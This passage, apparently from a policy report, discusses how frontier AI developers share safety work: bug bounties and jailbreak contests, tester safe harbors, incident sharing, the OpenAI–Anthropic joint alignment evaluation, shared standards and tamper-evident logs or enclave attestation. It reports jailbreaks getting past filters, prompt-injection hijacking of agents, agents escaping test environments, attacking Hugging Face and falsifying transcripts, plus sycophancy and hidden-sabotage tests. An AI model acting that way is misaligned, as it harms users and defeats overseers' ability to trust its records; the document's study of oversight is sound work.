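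Shared funding depends on cooperation most of all. With a common fund, auditors would no longer be paid directly by the companies they audit, as happened with the central fund in Gujarat. If only the careful firms contributed, they would bear the whole cost. Brundage and colleagues see the same danger in audits generally, so they want every frontier developer to take part. A government could impose the charge by law. Without a law, developers would have to agree among themselves on the charge and on what happens to a firm that doesn't pay.

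Auditors who work for several developers can also spread good safety practices among them, which Brundage and colleagues count as a benefit. But these auditors may also know each developer's release plans, and Brundage and colleagues note the worry that they could leak such information to rivals. The remedies are much the same as for any other secret: separate teams, strict confidentiality, and public reports that leave out release dates and other commercial plans.

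## Bug bounties and outside testing

Auditors work in small teams, and a company usually decides which ones get access. A bug bounty lets many more people look for flaws and pays only those who find something. Software companies have long used bounties to learn of security flaws before criminals exploit them. Someone who discovers a flaw could publish or sell it, and the reward gives them a reason to tell the company instead.

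### How a bounty works

The company first sets the scope, meaning the systems that outsiders may attack and the methods they may use. It lists the kinds of flaw it will pay for and ranks them by severity, paying more for those that could do more damage. It also sets a disclosure rule for how long the finder must keep quiet while the company makes repairs, usually 90 days in software security. This deadline protects users from early publication and stops the company from burying the report.

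In May 2026, Anthropic published rules of this kind for security flaws in its own systems. Testers must send enough detail for staff to reproduce the flaw. Anthropic pays only the first person to report a flaw, and gives a single reward for several flaws with the same underlying cause. It promises to acknowledge each report within three business days. It asks testers to wait for its written confirmation before publishing, which gives the company more control over timing than a fixed deadline would.

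A company that hires a red team chooses the attackers and pays for their time, whether or not they succeed. It can show them unreleased models and direct them to the dangers that concern it most. It also knows how many hours they worked, which makes a failed attack easier to interpret. OpenAI keeps a network of such testers and vets them through applications. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, some of them work as little as five to ten hours a year. A bounty can attract people the company would not have thought to hire, but the company often cannot tell how hard they tried.

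In 2020, Brundage and colleagues proposed extending bounties from software bugs to bias and safety flaws in AI. Until then, people who noticed that a system treated one group unfairly had mostly turned to journalists or social media, because developers offered no formal way to report it and no reward. The proposal was for a pilot, because AI flaws differ from software bugs in ways that complicate the rules. A programmer can often fix a bug with a few lines of code, but a biased model may have no ready fix. Brundage and colleagues suggested that a developer might still pay for the report, because users benefit from knowing about the flaw. They also warned that some flaws take extensive analysis to find, and that there might be too few bounty hunters to give strong assurance.

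### What a bounty can prove

One valid report refutes a developer's claim that nobody can get past its filters. If no reports come in, the developer can claim only that nobody who accepted its rules reported a qualifying flaw during the stated period, given the access and reward on offer. To argue that the system is hard to break, the developer also has to show who tried and how hard they tried.

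The simplest such argument treats each attack as a separate trial with the same probability of success, *p*. The probability that *n* attacks all fail is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 failed attempts, the bound is about 1 per cent. If the true success rate were higher than that, a run of 300 failures would happen less than one time in twenty.

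Two Anthropic tests show how little this can mean in practice. They concerned jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across a wide range of forbidden questions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes AI filters that check both what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could use a universal jailbreak to get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded.

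The prototype refused too many harmless questions and was expensive to run, so Anthropic built a more practical version. In February 2025 it opened this version to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a method that Anthropic judged universal. The company paid the four a total of $55,000.

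If each person in the first test counts as one attempt, the bound on the success rate is 3/183, or about 1.6 per cent. At that rate, five or six of 339 people would succeed. The two tests used different filters and questions, so they are not strictly comparable, but the first result did not imply that a larger group would fail. Even at a success rate of 1 per cent per person, the chance that at least one of 339 people succeeds is 1 − 0.99³³⁹, or about 97 per cent. With a universal jailbreak, one success may be enough, because the finder can share the method.

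The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose a tester makes 300 attempts by slightly rewording 20 ideas. If each idea either works or fails regardless of wording, the effective value of *n* is 20, and the bound rises from 1 per cent to about 14 per cent. So counting chats can make a system look far safer than counting people or methods would.

Attackers also learn with practice, so the success rate on the first day may be a poor guide to the rate on the seventh. If Anthropic had ended its public test after five days, it could have reported a perfect result. It also announced cash prizes only on the third day, so the money may have contributed to the later successes. In other respects the test was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week, although it could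 have updated them in normal service.

People who join a bounty are not a random sample of those who might attack the system. Criminals and government hackers may stay away, and someone who has found a valuable method may prefer to keep it secret. Skilled testers may have better-paid work. If one person had won the full $15,000 in the first test, the participants would have averaged at most $5 an hour. Many presumably joined for the challenge or the experience, so the size of the reward is a poor guide to what a determined attacker would have to spend.

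The result also depends on what the company counts as a success. In a separate automated test of the improved filters, 4.4 per cent of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts worked, compared with 86 per cent without the filters. The bounty could still end without a winner, because it rewarded only a method that worked on every question.

### Developer programmes in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have since turned their short tests for biological dangers into continuing programmes. In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) offered invited testers up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of filters it had not yet released. By March 2026 the maximum was $35,000, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), and accepted testers could use the latest protected model for free. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for one prompt that would get answers to five biological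 questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) made that programme permanent and private and raised the reward to $50,000.

A large reward that nobody claims is some evidence that the flaw is hard to find. But when they announced these programmes, neither company reported how many people had tried, for how long, or whether anyone had won. Without that information, outsiders can conclude even less from the 2026 programmes than from the 2025 tests.

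In March, OpenAI (2026) also launched a public bounty for other safety flaws. It covers attacks in which text hijacks an AI agent and makes it leak a user's data or do something harmful. An attack must work at least half the time to qualify. This rule keeps staff from spending time on flukes, but an attack that works one time in ten would still hijack about 100 of every 1,000 agents it reached. OpenAI excludes ordinary jailbreaks from this programme and handles some dangerous kinds of jailbreak in private programmes.

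Bounties for conventional security flaws have a longer record. OpenAI's program rewarded reports of 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported a further payout increase in November for exceptional critical findings. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also planning an AI-powered security sprint with outside researchers.

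Other contests cover several developers at once. In October, the security company Gray Swan relaunched its testing arena with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking models from leading AI companies, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). If the same people attack every model under the same rules, the results are easier to compare than those of separate company programmes.

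A company that runs its own bounty programme also decides which reports are valid. Anthropic judges jailbreaks by its "sole criteria and discretion". In June 2026, a researcher claimed to have jailbroken its Fable 5 model. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from that model and that the rest contained only publicly available general information, SecurityWeek reported. The company may well have been right, but outsiders had to rely on its account or the researcher's. An auditor could read a sample of rejected reports and state whether the rejections were fair.

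### Legal protection for testers

Someone who tests an AI system without an invitation may break the developer's terms of service, even if they are trying to make the system safer. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, describe two US laws that add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who bypass technical locks on copyrighted works. It was unclear how either law applied to attacks on AI models, so a tester without a lawyer has good reason not to risk being sued.

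Losing an account is a more immediate risk. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist investigating whether its image generator copied existing work. Such suspensions could cost hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and a researcher who needs the account for other projects loses more. Some researchers therefore chose milder tests or shared their findings only with friends. This evidence came from informal conversations among people who had gone ahead with their research, so it leaves out anyone the risk had deterred altogether.

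Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. The company could not be the only judge of good faith, because otherwise it could withdraw the protection from anyone whose findings embarrassed it. Under a technical safe harbor, the company would try not to suspend these testers' accounts and would restore any it suspended by mistake.

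A criminal could claim to be a researcher, but under Longpre and colleagues' proposal the protection would depend on what testers did, so anyone who broke the law or the disclosure rules would lose it. That works well for most flaws, but it comes too late if someone has already extracted instructions for a weapon. They also suggest having universities or non-profits vet testers in advance and answer for any misuse of the access they give out, which looks safer for the most dangerous subjects. The developer would still have to accept partners who might criticise it.

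OpenAI broadened its legal promise to cover some safety research after seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal. But in February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. That year Longpre and a larger group of researchers published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which called for standard flaw reports, broad disclosure programmes with legal protection, and a shared system for sending reports to everyone affected.

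In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it agrees not to take legal action over good-faith tests, to relax the terms of service that would forbid them, and to support the tester if someone else sues. The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls, and it cannot bind prosecutors. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has had a policy against charging people for good-faith security research, but HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that this policy does not necessarily cover all AI research.

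Adoption is voluntary, and the major developers still set their own terms. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Muir and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of service of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025 and found that they varied substantially. In its security rules of May 2026, Anthropic promised not to sue good-faith testers and to generally presume good faith if they followed its guidelines. But it kept "final and sole discretion" to decide who had acted in good faith, the condition that Longpre and colleagues had objected to two years earlier. The rules exclude jailbreaks and other problems with a model's outputs, which testers have to report separately.

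### Flaws that several developers share

Developers train their models in similar ways and often use the same software, so a method that defeats one company's safeguards may work on another's. Old methods can also work on new models. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reported that 11 previously known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 on its first day. Hall was writing for 0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for AI flaws and has a commercial interest in such counts. A developer that never hears about a known jailbreak can't test for it before release.

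The dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026 also showed why developers need a common way to describe flaws. Amazon researchers had found a way past some of the model's cybersecurity safeguards. After learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on 12 June, three days after the release. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned to general use on 1 July.

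According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software weaknesses that the Amazon report described Fable 5 finding, and every model Anthropic tested could write the one piece of attack code in the report. Anthropic had a strong interest in that conclusion, though anyone with access to the models and the report could repeat the test. The result shows that attackers could get the same help elsewhere, but not that the same jailbreak worked on the other models. The developers and the government had no agreed scale for rating how serious the report was.

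Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. The published draft rates each jailbreak from 0 to 4, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. The rating depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily others can learn the method. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools rates 0, whatever its other features.

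The first criterion makes the rating depend on other companies' models. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find it then, when no other tool could, would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would rate 0 now because every security scanner detects the vulnerability. A developer therefore needs to know what rival models can do before it can rate a flaw in its own. The developer also has a reason to choose low scores. Under the draft, reviewers can raise the calculated rating but not lower it, which doesn't help if the scores used to calculate it are too low.

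Besides a severity rating, other developers need the model version, the test conditions, how often the method worked and enough detail to repeat it. If the tester writes to each company separately, one may publish its fix while another is still vulnerable. A coordinator could receive the report once, confirm the flaw, warn every affected developer in confidence and set a single publication date. It could do this before anyone was harmed, whereas industry bodies that share incident reports often learn of a flaw only after something has gone wrong.

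Confidentiality agreements can currently prevent testers from warning other companies about shared flaws. In its security programme, Anthropic lets testers report similar flaws to other companies and promises never to restrict such reports. But testers in its model safety programme need its consent to reveal a jailbreak to outsiders, including a rival whose model may have the same flaw, even after Anthropic has fixed the problem. OpenAI also requires a non-disclosure agreement for its biological programme. Both companies could add an exception for reports to a coordinator without letting testers publish dangerous details. The coordinator could then pass on only the technical facts, which would also reduce the risk under competition law.

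## Incident sharing, joint testing and shared standards

A coordinator can pass a tester's findings to several companies without bringing them together, but some safety work requires rivals to deal with each other directly. In incident sharing, developers tell one another about failures and near-failures in their systems. In joint testing, they run safety tests on each other's models. A shared standard is a written rule that several developers follow when they test a model, report on it or decide whether to release it.

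### Telling rivals what went wrong

The main channel for incident sharing is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines "incident reporting" as formal notice to a government authority after an event that meets set criteria. It uses "information sharing" for what companies tell each other, which is usually voluntary and continuous. For example, one developer might warn another about a jailbreak that has harmed nobody, even though no law requires it to tell a regulator.

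The right amount of detail in an incident report depends on who receives it. Another developer's engineers need enough technical detail to repeat the attack and block it. A regulator also needs to know who was harmed, when the company found out and what it did next. The public usually doesn't need to know how the attack works. If a company writes one report for all these readers, it will probably either leave out what the engineers need or show attackers how to carry out the attack.

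Reporting a failure embarrasses the company that reports it and benefits its rivals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are six developers and that a company loses 3 points for each report it sends, through bad publicity, lawyers' time and the risk that someone will use the report against it. The other five gain 1 point each, so the total benefit exceeds the harm, but the sender is still 3 points worse off. If all six send one report, each gains 5 points from the others' reports and loses 3 from its own, for a net gain of 2. A company that stays silent while the others report gains the full 5. Each company is better off staying silent whatever the others do, so they may share no reports even though all six would gain if everyone reported.

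One remedy is to let only contributors see the pool. If the other five companies contribute, the sixth then has a net gain of 2 if it reports and nothing if it doesn't, so it reports. It might still send only trivial reports to keep its access, so somebody would have to judge whether its reports were useful. The other remedy is to make reporting less risky for companies through confidentiality and legal protection. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage, or if joining a sharing scheme triggers a duty to report to a regulator.

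### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025 all the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information, which the organisation described in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material that a model learns from.
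- Threats, such as evidence that a particular group is trying to break into a developer's systems or manipulate its models.
- Capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act without human direction.

Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving filters, designing tests and preparing for incidents. A company that learns of a jailbreak of a rival's model may use it to strengthen its own safeguards, but not in its advertising.

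Some evidence suggests that members use the agreement. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, safety protocols and information about security flaws. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, which could serve either legitimate research or an attack. In May it added that the exchanges had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

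However, neither account gives the number of reports or an example of a fixed flaw, or indicates whether all six companies contribute. An industry body is vouching for its own scheme, and outsiders can't check the claim. The Forum could publish yearly totals for each category without revealing secrets, and an auditor could compare them with the Forum's records.

The most specific account of the agreement in use is an April 2026 Hindustan Times article, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, which reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one, which can cost far less than building an equally good model from scratch. It is adversarial when it breaks the stronger model's terms of service. The copy may lack the original's safeguards, which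 is a security concern, but copies also undercut the American companies on price, and unnamed US officials put the cost at billions of dollars in annual profit.

The same exchange of information can protect both the public and the members' income. Chris Meserole, who runs the Forum, told Congress in June that companies needed clear guidance on what security information they could share under antitrust and export control law. He said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

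Some recent failures don't fit the agreement's categories well. When an agent gets out of a test environment, there may be no attacker and no single flaw to repair. On 4 August 2026, members of an alliance of more than 120 technology organisations, led by Nvidia, proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange for such cases. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* quotes a security specialist, Jacob Krell, who expects the most valuable reports to concern near misses. If an agent tries to cross a boundary and fails, the company running it has little reason to publish the attempt, but other companies running similar agents would benefit from knowing about it. The exchange was still a draft, with an open call for help writing its rules.

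### Reports to governments

Governments, unlike voluntary schemes, can compel companies to report incidents. The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, applies only to developers of the most capable models. Those that sign it agree to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A first report is due within two days if a model contributes to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Less urgent cases have longer deadlines.

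The Forum objects to deadlines that assume a company already knows the cause of an incident. The EU code largely avoids this problem because companies can file a brief first report and add to it as they learn more. The Forum also wants reportable incidents defined narrowly, with help from the companies that will have to report them, so that serious cases aren't lost among minor ones. That concern is reasonable, but these companies also benefit if they have to report fewer incidents.

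Reporting thresholds can also be too high. In July 2026, hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, but California officials said that the attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation. GovAI adds that the public learned of that year's incidents from companies, victims, government evaluators and independent researchers.

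Australia announced on 10 November that it would require frontier developers to report incidents rapidly. The law firm Piper Alderman noted in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) that the announcement left out limited-use protection, which would restrict how the government could use a company's report against it. A separate government review did recommend exploring ways to protect those who report incidents and near misses. Without limited-use protection, a company's lawyers may advise it to report as little as the law allows.

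National schemes also leave gaps when a developer, its agents and their victims are in different countries. On 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international incident-reporting pilot, arguing that the lessons should not stay within one country or company, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

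### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Incident sharing starts after something has gone wrong or nearly has. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tried to find problems earlier by running their own safety tests on each other's models. They published the results on 27 August, Anthropic's in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) and OpenAI's under a similar title (OpenAI, 2025).

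Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six models were already on sale, so the tests could not delay a release. Each company tested through the other's developer API, and each relaxed some of its own filters to keep them from blocking the tests. The companies exchanged results before publication to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings.

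For its largest test, Anthropic had an AI agent play the user and invent difficult situations, such as a financial adviser who wants to sell risky investments to a retired widow. A second AI, the judge, scored the models' behaviour over roughly 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones. Both were versions of Claude, although the judge usually could not tell which model it was scoring. OpenAI mostly used tests from its own safety work, which checked whether a model kept a password secret, resisted jailbreaks, invented facts or deceived the people in charge of it.

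Anthropic found no model from either company "egregiously misaligned", but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with clearly harmful requests, including advice on attacking sporting events, and in most cases a simple request was enough. OpenAI's o3 was often as good as Anthropic's best public models or better. That finding is easier to believe because Anthropic had no commercial reason to praise a rival's product. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with users and praise for them.

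In OpenAI's tests, the Claude models were the best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. In a test for invented facts, they refused to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions, which limited their false statements but made them less useful. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but invented more facts.

Some of the differences came from the tests rather than the models. Anthropic's agent gave the models their tools through a text format built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with it in about 6 per cent of all transcripts. In a separate test of hidden sabotage, the Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of that gap to differences in how well the models could work with Anthropic's software, which discarded their hidden reasoning between turns.

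OpenAI's tests had a similar problem. One replayed conversations that human testers had developed to defeat OpenAI's own models, so it could easily miss weaknesses peculiar to Claude. In a jailbreak test, Claude seemed slightly weaker than o3 and o4-mini, but staff who read the replies concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader. Neither company claimed to have ranked the models precisely.

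The exercise was therefore better at finding blind spots than at comparing the companies. Anthropic expects such coordination to remain a small part of its testing, because it takes a lot of organising and testers may not know how to get the best results from a rival's model. It prefers to publish its tests so that anyone can run them. OpenAI thought standard testing software would make another round easier.

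OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* reports that Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI thought such work was becoming more important. But the two companies do not appear to have repeated the exercise by late 2026. In September 2026 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, proposed that competing developers test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Such tests could change the launch decision, but they would also give a rival access to an unreleased product.

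### Three kinds of standard

The problems with the joint tests show why developers need to agree on how to test before they compare results. Car emissions rules illustrate the different kinds of standard. A measurement standard sets out how to test the exhaust, a reporting standard specifies which results the manufacturer must disclose, and a performance standard sets the limit a car must meet to go on sale.

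For AI, a measurement standard specifies the questions, the conditions and the scoring. ISO/IEC TS 4213, an international specification published in 2022, does this for systems that sort items into classes, such as spam and genuine email. A tester can usually establish the right class for each item and count the errors. It is much harder to write an equally exact test for whether a model would help someone make a weapon. The EU code calls for evaluators to draw out a model's full abilities and guard against sandbagging, but they choose much of the method themselves.

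Companies can follow a common reporting standard without running the same tests. Under the EU code, a signatory gives the AI Office a report on each new model covered by the safety chapter, which describes the model's risks, tests and safeguards. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum published a brief on reporting tiers for biological safety evaluations. Such rules let a reader see what each company did, even if their approaches differed.

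Performance standards are the most contentious, because they can keep a product off the market. The EU code requires a signatory to decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, to justify that choice, and not to release a model whose risks exceed that level. Because each signatory sets its own level, two companies can both comply while accepting different risks, although the AI Office can question their reasons.

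### How two models can both pass

Suppose developers A and B each announce that their model passed a jailbreak test with a score of at least 0.9 out of 1. Each developer asked its model one forbidden question in 20 disguised forms, and a grader scored each reply from 0 (fully harmful) to 1 (harmless).

Measure A averages all 20 scores. Measure B averages only the worst tenth, which here is the two worst replies. OpenAI used a measure like B in the 2025 exercise, where it tried roughly 20 variations of each forbidden question. The replies below are invented.

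| | A's model | B's model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | One, with badness 1 | Two, each with badness 0.1 |
| Average of all 20 scores | 19 ÷ 20 = 0.95 | 19.8 ÷ 20 = 0.99 |
| Average of the two worst scores | (0 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.50 | (0.9 + 0.9) ÷ 2 = 0.90 |

Both announcements are true, but A's model would fail badly on B's measure. Someone who tries all 20 wordings gets a fully harmful answer from A's model and very little harmful content from B's. The developers already use the same pass mark of 0.9, and that did not reveal the difference, so they also need to agree on what the score measures.

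Grading errors can also distort the scores. Suppose a third model steers every request towards something safe, and the grader misgrades one of those replies as full cooperation. This model gets 0.95 on A's measure and 0.50 on B's, the same as A's model, although it gave no harmful answers. OpenAI found errors of this kind for every model in its jailbreak test, and they were more frequent for the two Claude models. In a shared test, people therefore need to check a sample of the grades by hand. The rules must also specify whether the filters are on.

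To stop developers from training their models on a common test, an independent body could publish the method but keep the current questions secret, replacing them as they leak or become outdated.

### Who writes the rules

The main objection to shared standards is that the leading companies will write them to suit themselves. They might set requirements that newcomers cannot afford, or insist on filters that a developer cannot enforce once it lets people download its model. They might also set a pass mark that their own models already meet, then cite their certificates when legislators call for stricter rules.

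A plan that emerged in September 2026 made this concern more pressing. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch a standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by early 2027 and without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The plan grew out of wider safety talks between the three companies.

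李 reports in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* ("Google, OpenAI and Anthropic push ahead with an AI safety organisation, to start as early as the end of this year") that SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for incident reports, work out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. Meta and many developers of downloadable models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, but SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models reached a level of ability that SAFA would define. Some people in the industry feared that these developers would have little say in the rules. Their concern seems fair, because the founders would decide both the rules and which rivals had to follow them.

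In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had suggested a body with government backing. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that he compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the American securities industry polices itself. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected industry-wide coordination and argued that each company should answer for its own products.

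Supporters of shared standards can reply that the body should admit any developer that meets published conditions and give some of the voting seats to people who don't work for any developer. The draft for the Shared AI Findings Exchange follows this approach. The exchange's governors would represent interests from across the industry, and no single vendor could control the findings. The Frontier Model Forum is less open. In February 2026 it planned to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier companies.

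Some developers will stay out of shared commitments even when they are free to join. In November 2026, ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, signed an international declaration that promised early warnings and common technical standards. Google and Meta did not sign, although the declaration remained open to them, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. It was also unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

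Open membership gives only partial protection. A small company may be free to join but unable to spare an engineer for months of committee work, and members with weak safeguards could vote for a lower pass mark. The outside seats give stronger protection, provided their holders can block a standard, see the test data behind it and publish their dissent. Researchers, insurers and business customers would be good candidates, because they have less to gain from shutting out newcomers or making the test easy.

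The protection needed depends on the kind of standard. If the companies write a poor measurement standard, other researchers can run the test and expose its faults. A performance standard also involves deciding how much risk the public should bear, and knowing more about the models does not entitle the companies to make that decision. Governments could set the limit on risk and still rely on the companies for much of the testing method.

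## Technical records and proofs

A shared test helps only if outsiders can trust that the company ran it honestly on the model it sells. They could check this by reading the company's files, but few companies want to show them. Cryptography and secure hardware let a company prove a narrow fact about a file or calculation while keeping the rest confidential.

### Tamper-evident audit trails

In 2020 Brundage and colleagues recommended that standards bodies develop requirements for audit trails, or logs, in safety-critical uses of AI. An ordinary log is weak evidence because the company that keeps it can edit it after something goes wrong. A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable, though it doesn't prevent them.

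A developer can use a hash to show that it has not changed a record. A hash is a short string that a standard formula computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to build a second file with a matching hash. Suppose a developer finishes a safety test on 1 March, computes the hash of the results and sends it to an outside body, which records the time. In June an auditor asks for the results, computes their hash and compares it with the one from March. If the two match, the developer has not changed the results since it sent the hash.

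Two tricks could defeat this simple version. If the record contains only the word "pass" or "fail", an outsider can hash both words and see which one matches, so the developer should add a long random number to the record before hashing it. A dishonest developer could also deposit the hashes of two contradictory reports and later reveal the better one. To prevent that, the log has to be a single numbered sequence in which each entry includes the hash of the previous entry. Removing or altering an entry then breaks the chain from that point on, and the auditor can ask to see every entry of a given kind.

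When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, it found that the agents had falsified small parts of some transcripts. Hashing each message as it reached the log would reveal later edits, but it would not reveal that a message was false when the agent wrote it.

Cankaya's working draft *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a system for agreements between rival states in which the company would not make the first recording itself. Simple devices called network taps, placed on the cables inside a data centre, would copy the traffic between computers. The inspector receives only signed hashes of this traffic, and the company stores the readable records. When the inspector later asks for a random sample, the company enters it into a sealed system on its own site, which releases only the facts that both sides agreed to disclose.

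### Attestation by a secure chip

Matching hashes don't show which program produced a file. Some processors can help by running the program in an enclave, or trusted execution environment, which is an area of memory that the rest of the machine cannot read or change. In remote attestation, the chip sends an outsider a signed report of the software running in the enclave.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that uses attestation for safety tests. It works like this:

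1. The chip starts the enclave from published software and measures it, which means hashing the firmware and the programs it loads.
2. The chip signs these hashes with a secret key that nobody can extract. The manufacturer vouches for the key, so outsiders can check that the signature comes from a genuine chip.
3. The developer and the auditor compare the hashes with those of the software they approved. If they match, the developer sends in its encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted questions and scoring code.
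4. The enclave hashes the model and the test, runs the test and produces one overall score.
5. The chip signs a statement linking the score to those hashes, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.

A checker learns what score a model with a given hash got on a given test, without the developer seeing the questions or the auditor seeing the weights. If the developer later serves the model from an enclave, the enclave compares the model's hash with the log before answering, so customers can confirm that they are using the model the auditor tested.

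The prototype was slow and expensive, mainly because Amazon's enclaves ran on ordinary processors instead of the graphics processors (GPUs) that AI models normally use. A compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second at $5.80 per 100,000. The uncompressed model on a GPU produced 202 a second at $0.12 per 100,000, about 48 times cheaper. Schnabl and colleagues expect that secure GPUs could bring the overhead down to about five times.

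Compression also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test. The compressed model got 51.4 per cent and the uncompressed one got 58.9 per cent, although part of the gap may come from other differences in the set-up. A company can use an enclave to prove that it made the compressed model from the full one, but this doesn't show that the two behave alike. If it tests one and sells the other, it has proved little about how its product behaves.

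A frontier training run uses hundreds or thousands of GPUs working together. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still described secure GPUs as limited to one chip at a time, and so better suited to small, bounded checks than to full training runs. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described systems that also encrypt the links between several GPUs, which partly lifts that limit.

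Checkers also have to trust the hardware. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of the evidence depends on the enclave's design, an up-to-date list of approved software, and the manufacturer's signing system. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) says that enclaves are meant to resist attacks by other software, such as the operating system of a cloud company's server. A developer that owns its data centre can also physically open the machines. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on chips from several manufacturers so that each party can choose which one to trust, but a single broken enclave could then leak the model.

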